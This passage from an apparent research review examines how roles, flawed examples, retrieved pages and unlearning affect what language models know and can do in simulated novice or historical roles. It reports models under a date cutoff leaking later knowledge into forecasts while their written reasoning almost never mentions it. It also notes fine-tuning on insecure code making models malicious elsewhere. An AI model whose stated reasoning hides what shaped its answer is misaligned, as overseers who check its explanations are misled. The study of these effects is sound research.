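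The persona selection model also implies that an example's meaning depends on the request that came before it. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then a sign of obedience. Similarly, a wrong sum in a prompt could suggest that its author can't add fractions if the request was to add them correctly, but that its author is good at imitating weak pupils if the request was to imitate one. In Senthil Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the prompt introduced the flawed example as the way a pupil at that level would answer, so the models had little reason to treat it as evidence of their own weakness. That could explain why the example didn't lower some models' accuracy, but not why it raised their accuracy.

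### Inferred skill in chess

Chess gives a cleaner test of whether a model estimates skill. Online databases record every player's Elo rating, a number that rises with playing strength, and a model trained only on games has no Assistant persona to revert to. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models to predict the next character in records of 16 million games that contained only the moves.

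Karvonen then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on a copy with random weights. This shows that the larger model's activity contained information about player skill, but not that the model used it.

To test this, Karvonen had the models play 5,000 games in each of several conditions against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. Some games started from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. Karvonen also computed a skill vector, the average activity in games between strong players minus the average in games between weak ones, and added it to or subtracted it from the models' activity. The table gives the models' win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

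| Model and start | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger model, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller model, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Starting games with twenty random moves cut the larger model's win rate by 53 points, and the skill vector recovered half of the loss. The probe classified 99.4% of another 4,000 games with random openings as played by weak players. Karvonen suggests the model inferred low skill from the random moves and predicted more weak play.

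This is the strongest evidence that context can change competence through an estimate of skill. Copying can't easily explain it, because whether a move is good depends on the position, and the random moves contain no pattern to repeat. A general boost to the model's play can't explain it either, since the same vector added less than three points from the normal start. The cause of the other half of the loss is less clear, because random moves also produce positions that rarely occur between human players, and the model may play those worse. The probe was also trained on human games, so its results on random ones are less reliable than the 99.4% figure suggests.

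The gain in games with normal openings was small because those openings had suppressed little of the model's ability. Karvonen also notes that the average player in the training data was stronger than the models, so predicting a better player could not help much.

A rating stated at the start of a game is more like a role than a series of moves is. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) further trained a general language model on chess games and writing about chess. Many of the game records began with the players' ratings. The researchers then gave the model different ratings and scored the moves it chose by how often such moves had led to wins. Random moves would have scored about 50. The model scored 59.4 with a stated rating between 700 and 1000 and 59.8 with one between 2700 and 3000, a difference well within the margin of error. Feng and colleagues think the model had learned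 an average way of playing and largely ignored the rating.

Allie, a chess model by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, responded to ratings much better. The researchers put both players' ratings at the start of each of 91 million training games, and balanced the games so that weak and strong players appeared about equally often. They didn't write the ratings as ordinary digits. The model learned one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and any rating *k* in between was a mixture of the two:

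$$e_k=\lambda\, e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\lambda)\, e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

A rating of 1500, for example, is 60% weak and 40% strong, so the model did not have to learn separately what 1500 and 1505 mean.

In online games against people, Allie aimed to match its opponent's rating. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. The researchers then let it search ahead, exploring more continuations in positions where a person would think for longer. With this search, it performed at 2528 against the strongest group, and its average error across all groups fell from 127 points to 49.

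So a stated level can lower a model's competence to match, if training has linked the label to real behaviour at that level. It can't raise competence beyond what the model can do, and in Allie's case the missing strength came from search. The comparison with ChessGPT isn't exact, because the two teams measured strength differently and their models differed in many other ways. But it suggests that "act like a fifth-grader" often fails partly because few documents on the internet pair a label such as "fifth-grader" with that pupil's right and wrong answers to a whole test.

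The chess equivalent of the fraction prompt would be to give a model like Allie a rating of 800 and a series of master-level moves, then measure how well it plays. None of these three studies describes such a test. One advantage of the test is that both influences are known to work separately, at least in different models.

### Components that continue a pattern

The other explanation starts from the parts of a model. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads that bring information forward from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that copy earlier sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If token B once followed token A, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. In a conversation where every reply so far has been "EU",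 such a head finds what came after the previous marker for the assistant's turn and raises the probability of "EU" again, regardless of who is replying or why.

A model can't produce 11/12 by copying a token if that number appears nowhere in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a more abstract mechanism, in which certain attention heads attend to the answers in a set of examples and produce a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. When researchers add this vector to a model's activations, the model performs the task without having seen any examples. For instance, a vector derived from a few pairs of countries and capitals can make the model answer a new country with its capital.

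Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They switched heads off by replacing their output with its average over many prompts, and measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples each. Switching off function-vector heads sharply lowered accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, switching off induction heads lowered it little more than switching off random heads, as long as the researchers spared the heads that also helped to form function vectors. The difference between the effects of the two kinds of head grew with model size. Some function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more abstract one.

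This makes the two explanations harder to separate. A head might be estimating someone's ability if it condensed five sums into "answer as a capable person would", but not if it condensed them into "add these fractions". The function-vector experiments used tasks such as translation and grammar, which don't distinguish a strong author from a weak one.

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) traced copying more directly by giving older models such as GPT-J up to 40 examples of text classification. In one condition, every text of a given class carried the same wrong label. With 40 of these examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. In tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the specific wrong label the examples suggested. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, a larger effect than *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*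 found overall.

The researchers then decoded the answer that the model would have given after each layer. Accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples in the early layers, then diverged at about the same depth for almost every dataset. With wrong labels, GPT-J would have done better if it had stopped partway through. Switching off all the attention heads in its later layers raised its accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.6% and lowered its accuracy with correct labels by only about one percentage point. The same change did not help GPT-NeoX, a larger model.

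Halawi and colleagues also identified attention heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and promoted them, which they called false induction heads. Removing five of these, about 1% of the model's heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones, across 14 datasets.

We would expect the answer to change late whether the model works out the right answer and then copies a wrong one over it, or answers according to its estimate of the author's competence. Karvonen could read player skill most accurately from the final layer of the chess models, and suggested that the estimate affects the choice of move there.

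Removing such heads would also have side effects. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied how models learn off-by-one addition, found more groups of heads that help process false examples. Some of the heads that carry over a false rule also help with useful tasks, such as addition in base 8, so a model without them might resist bad examples but also learn less from good ones.

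### One bad example among eight

A single error would not change an ideal estimate of an author's ability much. In the worked case, with even prior odds, seven correct examples and one error still leave odds of about 36 to 1 that the author is the expert. The chance that the next answer is correct is only 1.5 percentage points lower than after eight correct examples.

Real models can be far more sensitive than that. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used two tasks that models can't do without examples. In one, the model works out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. In the other, it learns the meanings of invented words. The researchers changed one example in each prompt to follow a different rule, such as multiplication where the others used addition.

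Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the single bad example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also included seven good examples. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one on the symbol task, the new answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B, so the models were not just confused.

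The position of the bad example also changed its effect, although all the examples were independent and equally informative. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian sum, which gives the same total in any order. A predictor that assumed the rule might change partway through could reasonably give more weight to recent examples, but it would be solving a different problem from the one the researchers set.

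Probes showed that the models represented both rules in their early and middle layers. A clear preference for one rule appeared only in the last layers, where the two competed. Jiao and colleagues attribute the failure to two sets of attention heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in earlier layers, attend too much to certain positions, and their output changes sharply when the example there is bad. "Susceptible heads", mostly in later layers, reduce their support for the majority rule once a conflicting example appears.

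Switching off a few of these heads raised accuracy when the prompt included a bad example. The relative gain was up to 11% for Llama-3.2-3B, 10% for Qwen3-0.6B, and about 5% and 2% for the other two models. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy slightly, which makes it more likely that the chosen heads contribute to the problem, though they account for only part of it.

The examples in these tasks didn't indicate skill, since using a new symbol for multiplication is no less competent than using it for addition. The study shows that models don't always weigh examples as evenly as estimating skill would require, but it doesn't show that they fail to estimate skill. A single expert answer in a prominent position might weaken the effect of a novice role more than the odds suggest, and a single mistake might also do more harm than the odds suggest.

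Self-conditioning is more consistent with the model estimating what kind of author wrote the text, while the repeated wrong answers in Nam and colleagues' experiments are consistent with copying. Both processes probably occur, and the form of the examples affects which one dominates.

### When the default survives both

Neither explanation accounts well for a model that keeps answering correctly when the role and the examples both suggest low competence. In the worked case, adding one wrong exemplar to the novice role raises the odds for the novice from 20 to 240 and lowers the chance of a correct answer from 43% to 40%. Copying a flawed example should lower accuracy too. Yet the flawed example in Senthil Kumar and colleagues' experiment made Claude-3.5 more accurate when it played a weak pupil, and GPT-4.1 still gave mostly correct answers with the tutoring dialogue that Scarlatos and colleagues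 supplied.

Adding a third author to the calculation, a capable assistant playing a novice, would not be enough to explain the observed result. Wrong exemplars would then be part of the performance, so no number of them would show that the assistant itself is weak. But an assistant that played the part well would still give the novice's answers. To produce the observed result, it would also have to drop the part whenever it saw the right answer, which is the behaviour that needed explaining.

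The prior odds that the author is capable might also be too strong for one or two examples to shift. This is plausible for a model whose post-training rewarded correct answers on a huge scale. This explanation fits less well with the experiments in which a few contrary turns overturned a direct instruction, unless being correct is a much firmer part of the Assistant's character than obeying the user.

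Post-training may instead favour correct answers directly, without the model estimating who is writing. Marks and colleagues allow for this: they compare one kind of change to a filter on a simulation's output, and accept that longer post-training could teach behaviour that doesn't come from any character. Most of the research on attention heads can't show whether this happens, because it used small or old models, many without post-training. Models that reason before answering complicate the question further because they can start over.

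A long series of examples could distinguish a strong prior from a direct preference for correct answers. An experimenter could give a model the novice role, then 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 answers from a consistent novice. If the default is only a strong prior, accuracy should eventually fall to about the novice's level, along a curve like the one Bigelow and colleagues fitted. If post-training favours correct answers directly, accuracy should level off well above that level.

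Internal measurements could provide a second check. An experimenter would first need to find a direction for skill in a chat model, as Karvonen did in a chess-playing model. If the role and the novice's answers both moved the model towards low skill along that direction, but it still answered 11/12, the model would have represented a weak author correctly, and the default would have taken effect somewhere between that representation and the answer.

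## Retrieved documents and limits on knowledge

A role can limit what a character knows instead of what it can do. A model playing a ten-year-old who is weak at fractions can get one sum right and stay in character. If the child has never learned why the Moon has phases, however, even one correct explanation is out of character. The model should instead say "I don't know" or offer a childish guess, so experimenters who study knowledge limits often measure how frequently a model declines to answer.

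Like an exemplar, a retrieved document can bring out knowledge the model already has or add knowledge it lacks. An encyclopedia page on the Moon's phases would do the first for most current models, and a letter with the date of the child's school trip would do the second. If the simulated child explains the phases after the page is added to the prompt, the explanation may have come from the page or from the model's weights. It therefore helps to know first how well an instruction keeps the model from using stored knowledge when the prompt contains no document.

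### Instructed ignorance

Most of the evidence comes from instructions about dates. Researchers who test forecasting want a model to ignore everything after, say, 2018, so that they can ask it about past events whose outcomes are in its training data. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o with three sets of questions.

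| Set | Questions | Example and cutoff | Answer that respects the cutoff | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | The US president, 2022 | Joe Biden, not Donald Trump | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | The meaning of "TikTok", about 2010 | The sound of a clock, not the video app | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | The year of the Tokyo Olympics, 2018 | 2020, not 2021 | 19.2% |

On the factual and counterfactual sets, the model chose between two answers, and the researchers counted a success if the instruction made it switch. On the semantic set, they compared numerical representations of meaning and counted a success if the instruction moved the model's definition relatively closer to the old meaning, even if it didn't reach it. A random rewording would pass this test about half the time, so the 70% success rate should be judged against that baseline.

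The counterfactual questions are harder because they never mention what the model is supposed to have forgotten. The year of a particular Olympics does not seem to depend on the current date in the way the name of the president plainly does. The model can simply recall "2021", but to answer "2020" it has to recognise that COVID-19 delayed the Games, that the pandemic came after the cutoff, and that someone in 2018 would have expected the usual four-year cycle.

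Models trained to reason at length did much better on the counterfactual set. Depending on how the instruction was worded, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on only 13% to 20%. The two groups were close on the factual set, so some of the counterfactual failures seem to come from a missing inference rather than an inability to hold knowledge back.

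Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction with two short additions. Self-Recall makes the model state its cutoff in one sentence before it answers. Question-Recall makes it write one sentence of relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The table shows how often three models chose the right counterfactual answer.

| Model | Cutoff instruction alone | With "think step by step" | With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
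|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The gains are substantial, but the models still answered 30% to 41% of the questions incorrectly. The starting levels also can't be compared with those in the earlier study, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff. Even on the looser measure of switching answers, GPT-4o scored 57%, compared with 14% in Gao and colleagues' study with the same instruction.

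Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score, even though the reasoning models did well. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads the model to recall events from after the cutoff and then rely on them. Models trained extensively in reasoning may be better at going back and discarding these events, but neither study tests this.

The same team built a benchmark of 900 historical events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly. They set the cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the instruction alone and 89.5% with both additions, so it still confirmed about one event in ten. The benchmark's weakness is that "no" is the right answer whenever a cutoff applies, so a model that denied every historical event would get a perfect score.

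A model can use forbidden knowledge in a forecast without stating it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that their knowledge ended on 1 January 2023 and asked them to give probabilities for questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after every model's data ended. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

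The later questions were not much harder, as human forecasters' average scores on the two groups differed by 0.011. Under the instruction, the models' scores still differed by 0.064 to 0.097. When Li and colleagues also asked for written reasoning, the gap was 0.097 for reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to later events, so a reader who checked only the explanations would have concluded that the models were obeying the instruction.

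Only training can guarantee this kind of ignorance. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, each trained from scratch on text ending in a different year from 2013 to 2024. Tests of how well the models predicted text confirmed that each one's knowledge stopped at its own year. The models have only 1.3 billion parameters each, so they are far less capable than the models developers usually want to restrict.

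Limiting a model's knowledge by giving it a character from history or fiction has the same weakness as limiting it by date. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 characters and asked about things outside each character's world, such as a modern concept or someone from another story. They asked whether the character knew of the thing at all and, in a separate run, asked for a fact about it, offering four answers and the option "I cannot answer that question".

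| Model | Said the character would not know | Declined to give the fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |

The quiz format may exaggerate the failure, because four of the five options encourage the model to answer, but guessing doesn't explain it. When a model had recognised that its role wouldn't know a person or character but gave the correct fact anyway, Han and colleagues asked it about the same person or character again, this time with the model playing them. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 98% of these cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all of them, so the models had the knowledge and failed to withhold it.

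### A page the character has not read

Suppose a tool for trainee teachers simulates the child who doesn't know why the Moon has phases. The tool also retrieves reference pages, one of which explains that we see different amounts of the Moon's sunlit half as it orbits the Earth. A trainee asks the child why the Moon changes shape.

The model can interpret the page in at least two ways. The child may have read it, as homework or a moment ago, in which case she can repeat what it says. Or the page may be there only for the operator's purposes, such as keeping the facts of the lesson straight, and the child has never seen it. She should then say that she doesn't know, or give the common but mistaken explanation that the Earth's shadow is the cause. If the prompt doesn't indicate which interpretation is right, a correct explanation is not clearly competence leakage. The trained default probably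 favours using the page, since developers normally retrieve documents for the model to draw on.

Novels offer a good test because a reader can work out what each character knows. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels and put each one to a character at a particular point in the story. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and was supposed to refuse the rest. For instance, Inspector Lestrade should not confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made while Lestrade was elsewhere. All the methods below used GPT-5 mini.

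| Method | Correct, when the character could know | Refused, when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Character profile, no retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval from the whole book | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| ReverieMem, the team's memory system | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem without limits on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| ReverieMem with random limits | 30.5% | 77.2% |

Ordinary retrieval made the character much better informed and removed almost three-quarters of its refusals. The model behaved as if the character had read the book. ReverieMem records which characters could know each fact and retrieves only the facts the current character could know. With the same stored facts, these limits raised refusals from 49.8% to 81.2%. Random limits also kept refusals high, but only because they withheld facts the character should have known.

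The 81.2% is a best case because Tang and colleagues used the same records of who knew what to filter the retrieved facts and to decide which questions the character should refuse. The filter therefore removed exactly the facts those questions were about. A developer whose records contained mistakes would get a worse result.

In ordinary retrieval the model had some excuse, because the passages came from the whole book regardless of who knew what. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, took the excuse away by stating in the prompt what the character could perceive. In one kind of scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, while a character who speaks no Spanish stands nearby. A companion then asks the character what they said. Every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place, which gives a measure of how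 often the model would name the right thing by luck:

$$\text{net use}=\text{share of replies naming the scene's own fact}-\text{share naming the twin's fact}$$

If, hypothetically, 70% of replies mentioned the mirror or the warehouse and 5% mentioned the object or place from the twin, net use would be 65 percentage points. The hidden facts are arbitrary, so the model can't have learned them in training. The measure therefore isolates knowledge that the prompt supplied, which a test about the Moon could not do.

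Across 11 open-weight models, average net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. In another set of scenes, net use was also 72 points for private messages the character couldn't read, which most closely resemble a page meant only for the operator.

The models had mostly understood the restriction. When Zhang asked them out of character whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where a model answered correctly, net use was still 68 points, so a belief that the character has read the page can't account for leaks on this scale. The hidden fact also affected what characters did. When they chose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact moved their choice towards the matching place by 49 to 63 points in the four models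 tested.

Most of the proprietary models did far better, which shows that a model can learn to stay within such a limit. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of no more than 1 point in any of the four main conditions, and all six proprietary models used permitted content in about 99% of replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with a net use of 26 points for foreign speech, which fell to 3 points with high-effort reasoning. Reasoning rarely helped the open-weight models.

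Whether a model stayed within its character's knowledge could also depend on details unrelated to that knowledge. Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the record describing the scene. Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0 to 21 when several such changes were made together. Success with a single prompt format is therefore weak evidence that a model can avoid using a page its character hasn't read.

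Zhang suggests that fiction has taught models to write from an author's point of view, since novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention things the characters miss. Models told to write the character's line as the scene's author leaked the hidden fact almost as much as models told to play the character, with net use only 6 points lower. This fits Zhang's explanation but doesn't establish it, because both prompts contained the hidden fact, and a general habit of using everything in the prompt would produce the same result.

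Withholding the fact worked best. When Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away", net use across the open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, and permitted use hardly changed. For the simulated child, this would mean leaving the page out of the prompt that produces her answers.

Neither study shows how models treat a page when the prompt doesn't specify who can read it. An experimenter could put the same invented fact on a page in three prompts, telling the model in the first that the child has read the page, in the second that she hasn't, and in the third nothing about whether she has. If the model replied to the third prompt much as it did to the first, it would be treating retrieved text as something the character knows.

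### After removal from the weights

Instructing a model not to use certain knowledge leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it by training the model further until it no longer reproduces the chosen material, and some researchers have considered this as a way to build simulated novices. If the removal was complete and the model could still use a retrieved document, the document could only supply the knowledge again, rather than draw out knowledge the model still had.

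Ordinary unlearning often damages a model's ability to use a document in its prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) trained two models on facts about invented authors, applied six unlearning methods to some of those facts, and asked questions with and without the answer in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied answer. The table shows results for three of the methods, scored from 0 to 1 by another language model. The last column shows results for a modified version of each method, which the researchers call context-aware unlearning.

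| Model and method | No answer in prompt | Answer in prompt | Answer in prompt, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted material, removed the facts most thoroughly, but it also made the models produce gibberish when the prompt stated those facts. NPO, which trains the model to be less likely to give its old answers, could fail more subtly. When one prompt said that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the Gemma model replied that she grew up in Tokyo.

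The modified method adds a third term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{J}(w)=-\lambda_f L_f(w)+\lambda_r L_r(w)+\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)$$

Here *w* stands for the model's weights. *L*_f is its error on the material to forget, which training increases because of the minus sign, and *L*_r is its error on the material to keep. The last term measures how much the model's answers to a question *q*, given a document *c* that contains the answer, differ from the original model's, averaged over such pairs. The three λs set the balance between the terms. Training thus penalises the model both for recalling the fact from memory and for ignoring it in a document. With the last term added, the NPO models forgot slightly less, as their scores without the answer in the prompt rose by 0.06.

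Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, seem to have found that examples in the prompt do almost nothing to restore removed knowledge. They made 100 successive removals from Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on the removed abstracts and program code fell from 78.9% to zero. Five examples from the removed material in the prompt raised it to only 0.01%. Brief retraining on the removed material raised it to 78.2%, and retraining on the same amount of unrelated text raised it to 65.7%. Unrelated text could not have taught the model the removed information again, so the model must have retained much of it.

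Peng and colleagues put the answer itself in the prompt, while the five demonstrations were other items from the removed material. One paper's abstract contains little information about another paper, so the demonstrations could help only by reactivating knowledge still in the weights. They had little chance of doing so, because the repeated removals had ruined the model's performance on material it was supposed to keep. The test therefore can't show whether examples would revive forgotten knowledge in a model that still works. Both studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the test with demonstrations used only Yi-6B.

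Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that removing knowledge from a model's weights cannot by itself stop the model from using that knowledge when the context supplies it. After successful context-aware unlearning, the simulated child would be unable to explain the Moon's phases until the page was in the prompt, and could then explain them well. That would suit a child who had just read the page, but to simulate a child who had never seen it, the developer would still have to keep the page out of the prompt or rely on the model to ignore it.

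## Limits on ability over long conversations

A model that stays in its role for one answer may not do so for a whole lesson. When it plays a tutor or a pupil, it has to stay at the assigned level for dozens of turns, while the conversation fills with its own replies and the other speaker's questions. Language tutoring is a convenient first case, because a tutor for beginners only has to keep to short sentences and common words, and never has to make mistakes.

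### Spanish tutors held to a level

Language teachers often describe a learner's ability using the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which has six levels: A1 (beginner), A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2 (most advanced). Learners at A1 can use everyday phrases and say where they live, while those at C1 can understand long, demanding texts.

In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) told four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to tutor a student in Spanish and to keep their grammar and vocabulary at CEFR level A1, B1 or C1. Each model also played its own student, with a separate chat history. Each dialogue began with the student saying "Hola" and lasted nine turns. They ran 30 dialogues for each model at each level, 360 in total.

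The researchers scored the tutors' messages with three Spanish readability formulas, which combine sentence length and word length. They also measured message length, the distance between grammatically linked words, and how predictable the text was to another language model.

The instruction clearly had an effect. On one readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the B1 tutors averaged 4 to 9 points below the A1 tutors, and the C1 tutors 12 to 17 points below. But tutors at all three levels wrote longer and harder messages as the dialogues went on, and the gaps between the levels narrowed. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this "alignment drift" and interpret it as a return to unconstrained behaviour. The levels mostly stayed in the right order, although their scores largely overlapped.

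That interpretation goes a little beyond the data. The statistical test compared the levels over whole dialogues and did not include the turn number, so the evidence for convergence is the shape of the plotted averages. The study also had no tutor without an assigned level, so the plots can't show what the tutors were returning to. The C1 level restricted the tutors little, yet their messages also became harder, which suggests that conversations of this kind get harder even when no limit is weakening.

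Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan warn that the simulated student may have caused the drift, with each side adapting to the other. The student's prompt makes this quite likely, because it described "a student learning Spanish" without giving a level. An A1 tutor may well have been talking to a student who wrote far better than a beginner, and similar students would pull tutors of all three levels towards the same point. The researchers don't expect human students to make a substantial difference, because models also drift from their system prompts in conversations with real users. But a real beginner's simple writing might help an A1 tutor to stay simple.

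### Four things that grow together

By the ninth turn of such a dialogue, four things have changed at once, and each could weaken a limit in a different way.

| What grows | How it could weaken a limit | A way to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The model makes poorer use of any one part of a long text | Add neutral text before the instruction |
| Distance from the instruction | Recent text matters more than an instruction given long ago | Move the instruction and leave everything else unchanged |
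| Earlier replies | They act as exemplars of a level | Rewrite them at another level, keeping their length |
| Pressure from the other speaker | Hints, corrections and harder language invite a better answer | Rewrite the other speaker's lines and keep the replies |

No published experiment appears to vary all four for a role that limits ability. Several isolate one or two of them in other tasks.

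### Length

A longer prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can still find everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts of a problem at the start of a prompt, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

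Replacing the essays with blank space gave mixed results. On the same kind of problem, 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's score by 1 point and Claude-3.5's by almost 68, while Gemini's score on school maths rose by 6. The researchers also tried masking, which hides the extra tokens from the model but still counts their positions, so the question remains far from the facts. Accuracy fell again, and they concluded that length by itself hurts performance.

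Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for tasks that only require finding a fact. The prompts contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy was about 50%. Masking therefore seems to lower accuracy by itself, probably because it creates a gap in the numbering of token positions unlike anything in training. Filling the space with similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, cut accuracy to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more.

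The way a model distributes its attention suggests why. The share that goes to the relevant sentence is

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_{j}e^{s_j}}$$

where *s*\* is the sentence's relevance score and the *s*ⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 neutral tokens scores 10 below the relevant sentence. Together they reduce its share only to 96%. One rival sentence with an equal score halves it. Across five small models, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much a prompt hurt the model, while length explained at most 8%.

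Two other studies suggest that length matters less than content. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) more than doubled the length of each item in a batch with filler text and found that success rates stayed about the same. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text lowered the score of the right answer, but the drop stopped growing after about 50 tokens.

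The models in Liu's retrieval tests had at most 3 billion parameters, and reasoning may be more fragile than retrieval. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. A role instruction is probably more like Liu's sentence about the river, because the model has to keep using one statement that later text may contradict. If so, small talk should weaken a competence limit only slightly, and a turn in which the supposed novice shows real skill should weaken it more.

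A long conversation could also make a model playing a novice more accurate, because it loses track of the role, or less accurate, because it reasons less well. If the simulated novice becomes more accurate as the conversation goes on, poorer reasoning can't be the cause.

### The place of the instruction

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) moved instructions within prompts without changing the prompts' length. They tested 14 open models in October, using instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different ways of capitalising the same name. The instructions came from the operator (the business that deploys the model), the user, a tool or a saved note, and the researchers counted which instruction each reply followed. The percentages here cover only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

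When an operator's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction, Qwen models usually followed the later one. Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction in 6% to 17% of these conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system instructions highest, followed it in 63% and 76%. Moving the operator's instruction to the end raised these rates by 20 to 48 percentage points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss.

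This looks like an effect of distance, but a model might also treat an instruction moved to the end as an update. Models don't always follow the later instruction, though. They followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, and 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

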